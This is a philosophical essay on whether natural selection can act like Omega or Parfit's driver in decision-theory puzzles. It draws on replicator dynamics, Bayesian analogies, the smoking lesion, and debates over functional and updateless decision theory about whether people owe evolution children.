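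Many cases mix prediction and selection. In an example from a commenter on the post, an art lover sets up a contest because she predicts that it will turn up good work, the contest selects among the entries, and the artists try to predict what will win. Another commenter asks whether prediction is itself a kind of selection, in which a mind considers several hypotheses and keeps the one that fits best. A third replies that a predictor may well contain selection, but is defined by having beliefs about the outside world.

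Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes a distinction that is separate from the question of agency. A selection process can try many possibilities and keep the best, as a computer program does when it compares routes on a map. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, gets only one attempt and has to adjust as it goes. Natural selection seems closer to a selection process, since it works on many variants at once. But calling something a selection process does not settle whether it is an agent. A thermostat is hardly more of an agent than a breeding population is, and a chess player who compares moves in her head is both selecting and acting as an agent.

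Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without requiring a separate optimiser. For Flint, an optimising system is one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A growing tree is one example. A herd in a cold climate also seems to qualify if its fur thickens over the generations and starts to thicken again after a landslide happens to kill the animals with the thickest coats.

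By this standard, Omega doesn't really optimise anything in the hitchhiker story. It applies a rule once to one traveller without changing him, as a sieve sorts gravel. Barta said that the Predictor need only be an optimisation process, but sorting alone is enough for the traveller's problem. Optimisation begins when the survivors reproduce and the sorting happens again.

There is also some doubt about what natural selection optimises. In the discussion around *evolution is an observation not a process* (2024), one participant says he cannot explain what evolution is optimising towards in a way that would tell him what to expect. The opposing side grants that asteroid impacts push organisms in no particular direction, but insists that natural selection is an active force, "as much so as gravity". It says only that the target has something to do with gene frequencies.

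A trait can spread and leave everyone worse off, so "fitness" is not a complete answer. A forest tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seedlings. Once all the trees are tall, they get no more light than before, and each has a taller trunk to maintain. Selection favoured the taller tree at every stage, but it did not move the forest towards the state with the most offspring. The hitchhiker comparison is compatible with this, since it requires only that one disposition does better than another under present conditions.

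In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett treats agency as partly a question of usefulness. We take the intentional stance towards something when we attribute beliefs and desires to it and predict that it will act sensibly given them. This works well for people and chess computers. Biologists sometimes talk about natural selection in the same way, as if Mother Nature wanted hens to feed their chicks. This shorthand often gives the right answer, but it fails when it leads us to expect the consideration or inventiveness that a real agent with that goal might show.

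Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways of thinking that this shorthand conflates. Biologists may treat an organism as an agent whose traits serve a goal, such as survival or reproduction, or they may treat natural selection itself as an agent that picks the best variant. Okasha thinks the first can be justified, provided the organism's traits work together towards a single goal, but he is much more doubtful about the second.

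Okasha's distinction shows that Barta needs an agent most in the role of the traveller. The Predictor can be a process, but paying can be rational only for a traveller who chooses. In Barta's mapping, the traveller is an inherited mind that exists in many copies. A single hen may be a modest agent, with a goal and some picture of her surroundings, but it is harder to see a whole lineage of hens as one agent making one choice. Barta's argument about reasons seems to require something close to that.

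### When the terms can change

So far, we have assumed that the price and the chances of rescue are fixed in advance. A real driver may adjust them to the traveller, and then it matters a lot that he is an agent.

Suppose a driver can tell the most a traveller would pay, and asks for exactly that amount if it covers his trouble. One traveller refuses on principle to pay more than $1,000. Another values his life at $1,000,000 and would pay up to $999,999 to save it. The first gets home for $1,000, while the second pays $999,999 and gains $1.

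The driver could be replaced by a law under which people reach the city only if they would pay $5,000. The stubborn traveller would then die, while the accommodating one would pay and come out $995,000 ahead. Stubbornness is a good disposition when the other party sets the price by what it expects to get, but here the price is fixed. Stubbornness can also be fatal with a human driver, if he is equally stubborn and won't accept less than $5,000.

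Threats work in the same way. Suppose a blackmailer can tell who would give in and threatens only those people. He demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the victim $10,000. People who would pay lose $1,000, and people who would refuse never hear from him. But if a machine publishes everyone's secret unless they put $1,000 in a slot, those who refuse lose $10,000. Parfit's drug worked against the armed robber because the robber could see that threats had become useless, so it would not have helped against a flood.

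The inequality still holds in these cases, but the price and the chance of rescue are no longer constants. They depend on what the Predictor wants and on how it expects the traveller to respond. A traveller who knows only how often the driver rescued earlier passengers may not know what would happen to someone with a new disposition.

Natural selection does not bargain in this way. Yudkowsky's examples in *An Alien God* are wasps that paralyse their prey without numbing its pain, and old elephants that starve after their last teeth fall out. Painless deaths would disadvantage the wasps very little and would not reduce the elephants' reproduction at all. A human opponent would probably agree to such a small concession, but here, as he puts it, there is "no one to argue with". A hen cannot get better terms by being the kind of bird that refuses to feed a chick more than once a day, because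 her refusal does not change how much food the chick needs.

Coevolution is an intermediate case. Foxes are part of the test that rabbits face, and foxes evolve too. If rabbits become faster over many generations, slow foxes starve, and later rabbits face faster foxes. The terms have changed in response to the rabbits, although no agent changed them. But the change affects later rabbits rather than the ones that caused it, whereas a stubborn traveller can bring down the price of his own lift.

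The predictor therefore doesn't have to be an agent, but its terms must respond to the disposition of the individual who faces them. A pricing program with no inner life could estimate the most a traveller would pay and charge that amount, so a stubborn traveller would be charged less. Agents often adjust their terms in this way and selection does not, which is why "bargaining with selection" is a poor description of what organisms do.

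### Why there is a rule at all

A Predictor's aims can also explain why it rewards the people it does. Parfit's driver rescues travellers who will pay because he wants the money. Knowing this, we can predict what he would do in new situations. He would drive on if the detour cost more than the reward, and he would probably leave a traveller whose currency had become worthless. He might take a traveller who could pay in advance, even a dishonest one.

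Omega has no stated interest in the cent or the boxes, so nobody can work out what it would do if the story were different. The philosopher who tells the story stipulates the rule it follows.

Selection for parental care continues as long as unfed chicks starve and daughters take after their mothers. This explains the selection without stipulating it or requiring anyone to want it.

This explanation supports predictions of its own. Suppose food becomes so plentiful that newly hatched chicks can feed themselves. Unfed chicks now survive as often as fed ones, so *b* rises to equal *a*, and attentive hens lose eggs without improving their chicks' survival. In the wild, care should then become rarer, which we can predict from knowing what kills chicks. In the farmyard, we would also have to know what the breeder wants. A breeder who liked attentive hens might go on selecting them anyway, and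 one who cared only about plumage might have been raising neglected chicks by hand all along.

The traveller also can't owe the payment unless there is someone to owe it to. If he cheats Parfit's driver, he wrongs a person who helped him. Suppose instead that a law of nature returns people from the desert only if they will later burn a banknote. The survivors will all be people who burn banknotes, just as Barta's filter implies, but a survivor who kept his money would not be cheating anybody.

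## Does natural selection predict anything?

A process can sort travellers without having aims, but it needs something to sort them by. Omega examines the traveller before rescuing him. Several commenters on *You're in Newcomb's Box* rejected the whole comparison because natural selection doesn't examine anyone.

### The missing examination

The essay opens with Prometheus, a god who looks through blueprints for human embryos and creates only those he expects to make a certain choice as adults. It then puts natural selection in his place and claims that people exist because they are going to have many children. One commenter called this false. Selection leaves us with the descendants of those who reproduced, whether or not those descendants will reproduce. It does not model a person or contain anything like her reasoning, so what it did in the past does not depend on what she decides now.

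Another commenter made the objection in terms of timing. Omega knows how many boxes a player will take before the player takes them, whereas selection cannot act on a person's childlessness until she has died without children.

Prometheus judges before he creates, whereas nature tests animals that already exist. A third commenter allowed that, over long periods of steady selection, we can usually treat prediction and selection as equivalent because the generations blur together, but thought this shortcut fails when a single individual is deciding what to do.

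The essay explains the handle of a knife and the eyebrows on a face in the same way, by what they are good for, but only the handle involved a forecast. The knife's maker added it because he expected somebody to grip it. People have eyebrows because eyebrows kept sweat out of their ancestors' eyes, and a child born today will grow them even if she will spend her life somewhere too cold to sweat.

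Extinct species do not show that natural selection fails to predict anything, as the objectors claim, because a predictor can be wrong. We need to know whether an animal's prospects vary with what it is going to do, and if so, why.

They certainly do not vary with how many offspring it will have. In many species, as a commenter observed, most individuals never reproduce. Suppose each breeding pair in a stable population produces a thousand young. All thousand have parents who bred, but on average only two of them will breed. Predicting that a particular one will breed because its parents did would be wrong 998 times in 1,000. Ancestry is a better guide to dispositions, such as a tendency to feed one's young, than to success in breeding.

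### Induction from ancestors

One reply is that selection does predict, but crudely. A commenter thought readers could mostly ignore evolution's supposed demands, but granted that it performs "the simplest form of induction", predicting that whatever has worked before will work again. For example, a hen inherits a tendency to feed chicks because feeding chicks worked for her ancestors.

The same commenter explained why this is a poor way to predict what a person will do. With two parents, every child except an identical twin has a combination of genes that has almost certainly never existed before. There is no record of what that combination does, only of what some of its genes did in other combinations.

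The essay's author defended the comparison with two substitutes for Omega: a predictor produced by evolution and a look-up of the most similar past player. The evolved predictor doesn't help much, because it still examines each new player and so differs from Omega only in its origin.

The look-up is closer to natural selection because it relies on somebody who has already played, and never examines the player. A parent is a reasonable candidate for that earlier player, but a commenter raised a problem. Suppose children make the same choice as their parents 95 per cent of the time, box B is full if the parents took one box, and only the children of one-boxers exist. Then every player has a full box, and the 5 per cent who take both boxes leave with an extra $1,000. The contents of box B do not vary with the players' choices, even though players usually choose as their parents did.

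This result depends on two-boxers having no children. If they have some, a few living players face empty boxes, and a player's choice gives some information about whether her box is empty.

### Inheritance as a common cause

The state of the traveller's brain in the desert causes Omega to expect payment and later causes the traveller to pay. The rescue and the payment go together because of this common cause. A predicted act does not cause the prediction, even when the prediction comes true.

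Inheritance can produce the same pattern. A hen with a tendency to feed chicks feeds her daughter, who inherits the tendency and later feeds chicks of her own. Hens that feed their chicks are therefore more likely to have been fed by their own mothers. The inherited tendency causes both the mother's behaviour and the daughter's. The daughter's behaviour did not cause her mother's, and she need not have learned anything from being fed.

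Omega examines the traveller himself, whereas the daughter's treatment depends on a trait in her mother. The daughter's future conduct will match the treatment she received only if she inherits the trait and it affects her as it affected her mother, and neither is guaranteed.

To see how much depends on inheritance, suppose a farmer swaps all the eggs between nests at random. Whether a chick gets fed now depends on a foster mother whose traits are unrelated to its own, so we can't infer from its future conduct how it was raised. Selection for feeding also stops, because an attentive hen still spends effort feeding the chicks in her nest, but her own chicks do no better than anyone else's. Swapping the travellers' parents, by contrast, would not change Omega's predictions.

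Two commenters disagreed about a hypothetical gene, G, that makes people decide against having children. One argued that ancestors who carried G would have had no children, so their supposed descendant would not exist. The other replied that anyone who has inherited G does exist, and that her ancestors who carried it did reproduce. Both are partly right. A gene that always prevented reproduction could appear only as a new mutation. A gene that only made childlessness more likely could last for generations, but everyone who inherited it would descend from carriers who had children anyway.

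### Carers and non-carers

A simple example shows how accurate this kind of prediction can be. Suppose each animal has one parent, carers leave an average of two surviving offspring, and non-carers leave an average of 0.5. Suppose also that one in a hundred offspring differs in type from its parent.

Suppose a population starts with 100 carers and 100 non-carers. The carers leave 200 offspring, of which 198 are carers and two are non-carers. The non-carers leave 50, of which 49.5 are non-carers and 0.5 are carers, on average. The next generation therefore has 198.5 carers, of which 198 (99.7 per cent) had a caring parent, and 51.5 non-carers, of which only two (3.9 per cent) had a caring parent.

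These figures change as carers take over the population. Taken alone, they would make selection look like an excellent Predictor, because nearly all the animals that will care for their young received care, and nearly all the others did not.

| Generation | Share of animals that are carers | Carers with a caring parent | Non-carers with a caring parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 99.7% | 3.9% |
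| 2 | 93.0% | 99.9% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | over 99.9% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 98.6% | over 99.9% | 70.0% |
| at balance | 98.7% | over 99.9% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the population has reached a balance between mutation and selection. New non-carers appear by mutation as fast as selection reduces their share. Out of 10,000 animals, about 9,867 are carers and 133 are non-carers. The carers produce roughly 197 non-caring offspring by mutation, and the non-carers produce only 66 that take after them. Three quarters of the next generation's non-carers are therefore new mutants, whose parents looked after them. (The population nearly doubles every generation in this example, which could not go on for long, but only the shares matter here.)

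The trait is inherited equally reliably in every row. In each, 99 per cent of animals are the same type as their parent, so guessing an animal's type from its parent's would be right 99 per cent of the time. At balance, however, most of the wrong guesses are about non-carers, and non-carers are so rare that the wrong guesses about them outnumber the correct ones. A test for a rare disease can go wrong in the same way, if most of the people who test positive are healthy.

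The Predictor in a typical version of Newcomb's problem is 99 per cent accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Inheritance with 99 per cent fidelity does not guarantee similar accuracy about both carers and non-carers, because whether a non-carer probably had a caring parent depends on how common carers were in the previous generation.

At balance, the mutation rate has little effect on the share of non-carers who have a caring parent. If one offspring in a thousand switches type instead of one in a hundred, non-carers become rarer, but about three quarters of them still have a caring parent. The severity of selection matters much more. In the earlier example, attentive hens left three grown offspring and neglectful hens left 0.2, which means that about 93 per cent of neglectful hens at balance have attentive mothers. Severe selection eliminates neglectful families quickly, so most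 of the neglectful hens alive at any time come from attentive ones. If neglectful hens left no offspring at all, every living hen would have had an attentive mother, whether or not she would go on to be attentive herself. This corresponds to the commenter's finding that every player gets a full box.

Counting only survivors may seem unfair, since Omega's record also includes the travellers it left in the desert. We can include the dead by starting with newly hatched chicks, six for each attentive hen and ten for each neglectful one. Suppose again that one daughter in a hundred switches type. If the two kinds of mother are equally common, 49 per cent of the chicks that would be attentive mothers grow up, compared with 2 per cent of those that would be neglectful. At balance the figures are 50 and 19 per cent, so a chick's chance of growing up still varies with its disposition, but less than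 when the two kinds are equally common.

The correlation is therefore real, but its strength depends on the population. Whether it gives anyone a reason to act is a separate issue, as is the correlation between animals that help each other.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

Some researchers call selection a form of inference on more mathematical grounds. They start from the replicator equation, a standard model of how the share of each type in a population changes under selection:

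*x*′ = *x* × *w* / *W*

Here *x* is a type's present share, *w* is its fitness, *W* is the average fitness of the population, and *x*′ is the type's share in the next generation. In the starting population of our example, carers have a share of 0.5 and a fitness of 2, and the average fitness is 1.25. Their new share, before any mutation, is 0.5 × 2 / 1.25 = 0.8.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, has the same form. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two illnesses. The patient then develops a rash, which appears in 80 per cent of people with the first illness and 20 per cent with the second. The overall probability of the rash is 0.5, so the probability of the first illness becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8.

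Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the terms of the replicator equation to those of Bayes' rule. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the likeness independently.

| Replicator equation | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|
| present share of a type | probability of a hypothesis before the evidence |
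| fitness of the type | probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true |
| average fitness | overall probability of the evidence |
| share in the next generation | probability of the hypothesis after the evidence |

The likeness is only partial. Harper treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation, because in the equation a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. A tree gains more from being tall among short neighbours than among tall ones, but the chance that an illness causes a rash does not depend on how probable the doctor thinks the illness is. Shalizi also calls Bayesian updating an especially simple case, equivalent to selection without new variation in a fluctuating environment.

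Campbell (2016) goes further in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, arguing that if Bayesian inference is by definition a process that involves a Bayesian update, and natural selection performs such an update, then natural selection is Bayesian inference, and inference does not require a mind.

Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that this gets the analogy backwards. Shalizi showed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but so do the shares of any quantities that each grow at their own rate. If an investor puts equal sums into two funds, and one doubles while the other halves, the first then holds 80 per cent of the money. The calculation is the same as for the carers, but neither fund has inferred anything. This seems to me the right response to an argument based only on the form of an equation.

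The likeness in form is therefore too common to show that selection makes inferences.

Even if we grant Campbell's conclusion, the inference is about the environment, not an individual. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) models organisms that reproduce faster the more energy they convert into useful work, and the population as a whole performs the inference. *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt and colleagues, 2025) treats each type as a rival statistical model of the environment, and the types that model it best increase their share. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes the make-up of a population as updating as information about the environment arrives. On this reading, a rise in carers from 50 to 80 per cent resembles growing confidence that young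 animals in this environment die without care, rather than a judgement about what one particular animal will do.

The 80 per cent figure gives every member of the next generation the same chance of being a carer, but a Predictor has to tell travellers apart, filling the box for one and leaving it empty for another. We would have to look at a particular animal's parent to say more about it, and the prediction would then rest on inheritance, as before. The evidence also comes late, because fitness in the equation is a number of offspring, and the parents have to produce them before the shares can change.

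Adding mutation introduces a step that statisticians do call prediction. A navigator tracking a ship by radar revises her estimate of the ship's position after each signal, then moves the estimate forward to allow for the ship's likely course before the next signal. This second step is the prediction step in a hidden Markov model, which describes something that changes by chance and that we observe only through uncertain signals. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) showed that the replicator equation with mutation has the form of this prediction. In our example, selection raises the share of carers from 50 to 80 per cent, and mutation then lowers it to 79.4 per cent. That is a prediction in the technical sense, but it still concerns the mixture of types and not any one animal.

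Iacovacci thinks mutation calls for a different analogy, in which each mutation is an experiment with the parent as the untreated control and the mutant offspring as the treated subject. If a carer has a non-caring offspring, the mutation's effect is 0.5 − 2, or a loss of 1.5 surviving offspring. He develops the theory for asexual organisms in an unchanging environment, assumptions that fit the carers well.

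His analysis splits the change in average fitness into two parts. The part due to selection is the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, and the rest is due to mutation. When carers and non-carers start in equal numbers, their average fitness is 1.25. Selection adds 0.45 and mutation removes 0.009, giving 1.691. Once the two effects balance, selection adds about 0.015 each generation and mutation removes the same amount.

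This analogy fits the objectors' view better than the Bayesian analogy does. An experiment gives its result only after the subject has received the treatment, and here the result is the mutant's own life. The parent shows how the offspring would have turned out without the mutation, so a Predictor that relied on the parent would be wrong about the mutant.

### When the environment changes

No forecaster literally sees the future. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) points out that learning systems make useful predictions by finding regularities in past observations that also hold for new ones. It argues that evolution can do something similar by shaping how organisms develop, so that selection for present conditions sometimes produces forms that suit conditions their ancestors never met. This is probably the best reply to the claim that selection cannot predict because it lacks foresight,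 but it works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the regularities persist.

Selection may also not be the source of organisms' apparent ability to predict. *Natural Induction* (2024) argues that the process Darwin described does not build models or learn to adapt better with experience. Where organisms seem to do these things, the paper attributes the ability to interactions within a developing system, which selection may act on but does not produce.

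A change in the environment can undermine the analogy by altering which disposition does best or how animals with a given disposition behave.

Suppose that after the carers reach their balance, conditions change so that they leave one surviving offspring each and non-carers leave two. Carers remain in the majority for another five generations, whereas a Predictor that knew the new conditions could have favoured non-carers immediately. Non-carers become the majority only because mutation has kept a few of them in the population. Under the replicator equation without mutation, a type whose share has fallen to zero can never return, just as no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis to which a Bayesian has assigned zero.

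Carers eventually settle at about 2 per cent of the population, whether the old conditions lasted a hundred generations or a million. Akyıldız argues on similar grounds that evolution works more like a tracking system than a learning one. In many models of this kind, the influence of old observations fades exponentially, so only the recent conditions, population state and mutations may matter.

A change in behaviour can act faster, because no genes have to change. In the first generation, 198.5 animals have inherited the caring trait and 51.5 have not. If these animals grow up in unfamiliar surroundings, and 40 per cent of those with the trait fail to care for their young, then about 131 animals behave as non-carers, and 81 of them had a caring parent. The share of non-carers with a caring parent rises from 3.9 to 62 per cent in a single generation.

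*You're in Newcomb's Box* anticipates the objection that people no longer live as their ancestors did. It argues that evolution has not stopped and that our parents' surroundings were part of our ancestral environment. If somebody says that her ancestors never met the ideas that might put her off having children, the essay suggests describing the situation more abstractly. Ideas opposed to reproduction have existed throughout history, and earlier people could also have reasoned their way out of having children.

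The more abstract description makes it easier to find an ancestor in a similar position, but it doesn't make the ancestor's choice a better predictor of the descendant's. Both may have thought about whether to have children and decided for unrelated reasons. One commenter argued that when a person overrides her instincts to follow an explicit decision theory, her choice has little connection to her genes, unless they also inclined her to adopt the theory. Omega would not have this problem, because it could examine her after she adopted the theory.

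Another commenter described a planet where inference from ancestors would work much better. Conditions there stay almost the same for an extremely long time. Every few generations the environment resets completely, and only hardy spores survive to start again, so nobody can leave messages or build up technology. An inhabitant could learn a lot about what she was likely to do from what her ancestors had done in the same circumstances. The commenter would take the essay's argument seriously on that planet, but not on Earth, because the commenter grew up in conditions completely unlike those of earlier generations.

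## If natural selection made us, do we owe it children?

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, by HonoreDB, argues that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem should also try to have as many children as possible. HonoreDB did not want anyone to act on this and asked readers to refute it. One commenter would take the argument seriously only if the planet never changed. The argument is a useful test of Barta's comparison, because if selection is a Predictor, the conclusion seems hard to avoid.

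### Prometheus and Azathoth

In the first part of the essay, Omega offers a player two boxes, A and B, each containing $100. She may take both or only box B, and her choice has no other consequences. Omega then tells her that Prometheus created her because he guessed, from the blueprint of her embryo, that she would take only box B in this game. His guesses are very good but not perfect.

The player gets $200 if she takes both boxes and $100 if she takes one, whatever was predicted. Her existence, however, depended on the prediction. Her existence takes the place of the million in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because she can be certain of it before she chooses.

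In the second part, HonoreDB replaces Prometheus with Azathoth, a name for natural selection borrowed from a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Azathoth supposedly creates people who will have many descendants, so anyone who takes one box, or pays Parfit's driver, seems committed to having as many as she can. This would often be harmless, but cheating, rape and murder can also leave a person with more descendants. HonoreDB tentatively answers that people should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they value, and so make some sacrifices to Azathoth but not obey completely.

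It is not clear what those sacrifices would be, whereas Omega specifies what it wants. One reader asked whether to copy the behaviour that gave her ancestors many children or to do whatever would give her many children now, and HonoreDB would not commit to either. Another commenter suggested that genes influence people's desire for sex and status much more than their decisions about birth control, so a person could satisfy Azathoth by having plenty of sex and using contraception.

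### The smoker's lesion

One commenter replied that the Azathoth case resembles the smoking lesion problem in structure, not Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person deciding, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

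Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. About 11 per cent of smokers then escape the cancer, compared with 89 per cent of non-smokers. On the simplest reading of evidential decision theory, smoking is worth about $109,000 and refraining about $892,000, so its followers refrain. Causal and functional decision theorists treat the chance of cancer as the same whether or not they smoke, so they smoke for the extra $1,000.

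In the commenter's comparison, the lesion corresponds to genes that incline people to act virtuously against their evolved drives. Somebody with such genes was less likely to have been born, just as somebody with the lesion is more likely to get cancer. Acting virtuously corresponds to smoking, and having as many children as possible corresponds to not smoking. So a person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the lesion problem can ignore Azathoth.

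The causal structures look like this:

- **Smoking lesion:** lesion → smoking; lesion → cancer.
- **Newcomb's problem:** the player's way of reasoning → her choice; the player's way of reasoning → the prediction → what is in box B.
- **Azathoth:** an ancestor's genes → the ancestor's children → the reader's existence; the same genes → the reader's genes → how many children she has.

In all three problems, the act and the benefit have a common cause, and the act does not cause the benefit. So the diagrams alone do not show that Azathoth is more like the lesion than like the Predictor.

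The two cases differ when the person changes her mind. If an argument persuades a smoker with the lesion to quit, she still has the lesion and the same risk of cancer. If an argument persuades a player to one-box before the Predictor examines her, the Predictor finds that she will take one box and puts in the million. A good enough Predictor could even allow for an argument that she will read only after the examination. The prediction depends on what the player's reasoning will conclude, whereas the lesion influences the smoker's reasoning by giving her a craving.

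Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with binding commitments. A causal decision theorist would gladly commit in advance to one-boxing, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before the cancer spreads, because that commitment would not improve her chance of survival.

Selection resembles the lesion in this respect. If a woman reads HonoreDB's essay and decides to have six children instead of none, her decision doesn't change how many children her ancestors had. Prometheus would have had to foresee that she would read the essay and what she would conclude from it.

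One commenter thought the case was closer to Newcomb's problem and distinguished an urge from a final decision. The lesion is linked only to an urge to smoke, and a person who already feels the urge learns nothing more about her lesion by giving in to it. The contents of box B are linked to her final decision, and the commenter thought reproduction was similar because people pass on their genes only if they eventually decide to reproduce. Another commenter answered that a person's decision affects whether her genes continue after her, but has no bearing on whether her ancestors passed them on. I think this answer is right, since the supposed reward is her own existence.

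Some evidential decision theorists also use the point about urges, in an argument called the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke only by making them want to, then somebody who knows how strongly she wants to smoke learns nothing more from smoking about whether she has the lesion. She can then smoke, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same defence leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, somebody who already knows how much she wants children may learn little about her genes from deciding whether to have them.

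The Calvinist doctrine of predestination can resemble either problem. In Philosophy Now's *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin*, God chooses whom to save by predicting who will sin, so behaving well is like taking one box. If God instead chose people for some other reason and his grace then made them behave well, good conduct would be a sign of salvation, just as not smoking is a sign of healthy arteries.

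### What if Prometheus only reads genes?

The same question arises about Prometheus, who has only a blueprint for an embryo. He might work out how the adult will reason, or he might look for a gene that he has noticed most one-boxers carry. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that functional decision theorists cannot draw this kind of line in a sensible place. MacAskill imagines a physical state, such as a lesion, that makes people take one box and also leads to money being in the box. Functional decision theorists take both boxes if the state leads to the money directly. He expects them to take one if an agent looks at the state and then puts the money in, and he sees no reason why the agent should matter so much.

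Heighn replies in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* that it doesn't matter whether an agent checks for the lesion. A functional decision theorist takes one box only if her choice and the prediction come from the same function, meaning the same rule for turning a situation into a decision. An agent who merely checks for the lesion isn't computing that function, so the functional decision theorist still takes both boxes. It follows that she also takes both boxes if Prometheus merely checked for a gene.

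MacAskill also imagines a series of cases in which the state gradually becomes more like a Predictor. Somewhere in the series, he argues, a tiny physical change would switch the right choice from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. Heighn answers that a tiny change can also push a Predictor's accuracy below the level at which one-boxing pays. But at that level the two choices are worth the same. By contrast, if sharing a function were all or nothing, a tiny change could alter what one-boxing is worth by nearly a million dollars. To avoid this, a functional decision theorist would have to allow sharing to come in degrees. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even the theory's founders admit they have no satisfactory account of what would be true if a function gave a different output.

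*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a more practical approach, in which an agent follows causal decision theory unless she can actually construct a match between her own decision process and some part of the world. She might manage this for a Predictor that runs a model of her, but it is hard to see how she could do it for a long line of ancestors, most of whom never considered her question.

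### Can someone who exists still earn her existence?

Many readers found a simpler objection to both parts of the essay. The player already exists, and nothing she does can change that. If she takes both boxes, Prometheus made a mistake and she has $200.

Causal and evidential decision theorists can rely on this objection, because the player can be at least as sure that she exists as she could be of money she sees behind glass. Functional and updateless decision theorists can't, because they pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker even though a traveller who has reached the city already knows he was rescued. One commenter who rejected Azathoth's demands still insisted that "I already know what the prediction was" is a bad reason for rejecting them.

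An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before she knew whether Prometheus had created her. Suppose she values existing at $1,000,000, and Prometheus uses 99 per cent of the blueprints for one-boxers and 1 per cent of those for two-boxers. A policy of taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,100, or $990,099, and a policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,200, or $10,002. She therefore takes one box and gives up the extra $100, even though she already exists and could take it.

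A commenter named Aris Katsaris tested this reasoning with a harsher version, in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If Prometheus is right 99.99 per cent of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for each one who takes the money. Katsaris would take the money. By the calculation above, an updateless agent mutilates herself as long as her life afterwards would still be clearly worth living, which is hard to accept.

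Katsaris also pointed out that the usual argument for one-boxing does not apply to Prometheus's game. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually go home with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. In Prometheus's game, all the players exist, and the one-boxers have $100 while the two-boxers have $200. There are fewer two-boxers, but none of them is worse off for having taken both boxes, so we can count a loss only if we include the people Prometheus never made.

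HonoreDB does include them, and thinks the universe is better with HonoreDB in it. Someone who doesn't mind never having existed can be updateless and still take both boxes, because the million in the sums above would be zero for them. So the updateless answer requires a preference for having existed as well as a decision rule.

Even people who favoured updateless decision theory disagreed about what it implied. One commenter first reasoned that, under the theory, a person should consider every copy of herself that faces the decision. People who were never created do not face it, so the existing copies should all take the $200. But the commenter became unsure after noticing that this reading seemed to lead to two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. On a different reading, the player chooses as if Prometheus, in worlds where he has not yet decided, were looking at what she does in this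 one. This reading leads her to take one box and is closer to how Wei Dai's program counts predictions of its output.

The player may also be wrong to think that her existence is settled. To find out what she will do, Prometheus may have to simulate her in such detail that the simulation is conscious. The player might then be the simulation, and by taking both boxes she could cause Prometheus to discard her blueprint. Even a causal decision theorist might therefore take one box, if she wants a real version of herself to exist. Natural selection doesn't run such simulations, so nobody deciding whether to have children needs to worry about being in one.

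### Ancestors who never read the essay

A functional decision theorist who would take one box from Prometheus can still refuse Azathoth if her ancestors did not share her reasoning, as several commenters pointed out. Her ancestors did not have children in order to have existed, so if she had children for that reason, she would not be mirroring anything they did. One commenter compared trying to trade with selection to thinking of a wonderful product and going to the market to buy it, only to find that nobody sells it because nobody else has thought of it.

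Another commenter illustrated the problem with a god who makes the same prediction about every player. The god expects everyone to leave box A, so everyone finds a million in box B. Box A holds a white elephant that almost nobody wants, so the god is nearly always right. But a player who likes elephants can take both boxes, because the god never considered how she herself would choose. People who don't want children are in a similar position. Most of their ancestors' contemporaries may have wanted children, but that didn't affect how anyone treated these descendants' own reasons.

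HonoreDB's defence was that earlier people could also have reasoned their way to not having children. One commenter doubted this and thought that ordinary people's decisions, including those about children, are only weakly linked in the sense that updateless decision theory requires, but admitted that this was an intuition. Someone else objected that ordinary people behave very much alike. They do, but a mother and daughter may both have two children for entirely different reasons, and a functional decision theorist cares only about the reasons.

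Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case that removes this way out. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended staying childless, his father would probably have done so, and the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than never have existed, so the theory tells him to have children. Schwarz considers this even stranger than the theory's advice to leave money in a transparent box.

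Heighn accepts the recommendation and illustrates it with numbers. Suppose life is worth $1,000,000 without children and $100,000 with them, and that the son's existence matches the theory's recommendation 99 per cent of the time. Having children is then worth 0.99 × $100,000, or $99,000, and staying childless is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. But Heighn objects that Schwarz compares this man with a causal decision theorist whose father also followed functional decision theory. That son exists because of his father's theory, then enjoys a childless life by following a different one. In a fairer version, each man's father would have followed the same theory as his son, and causal decision theorists would almost never be born.

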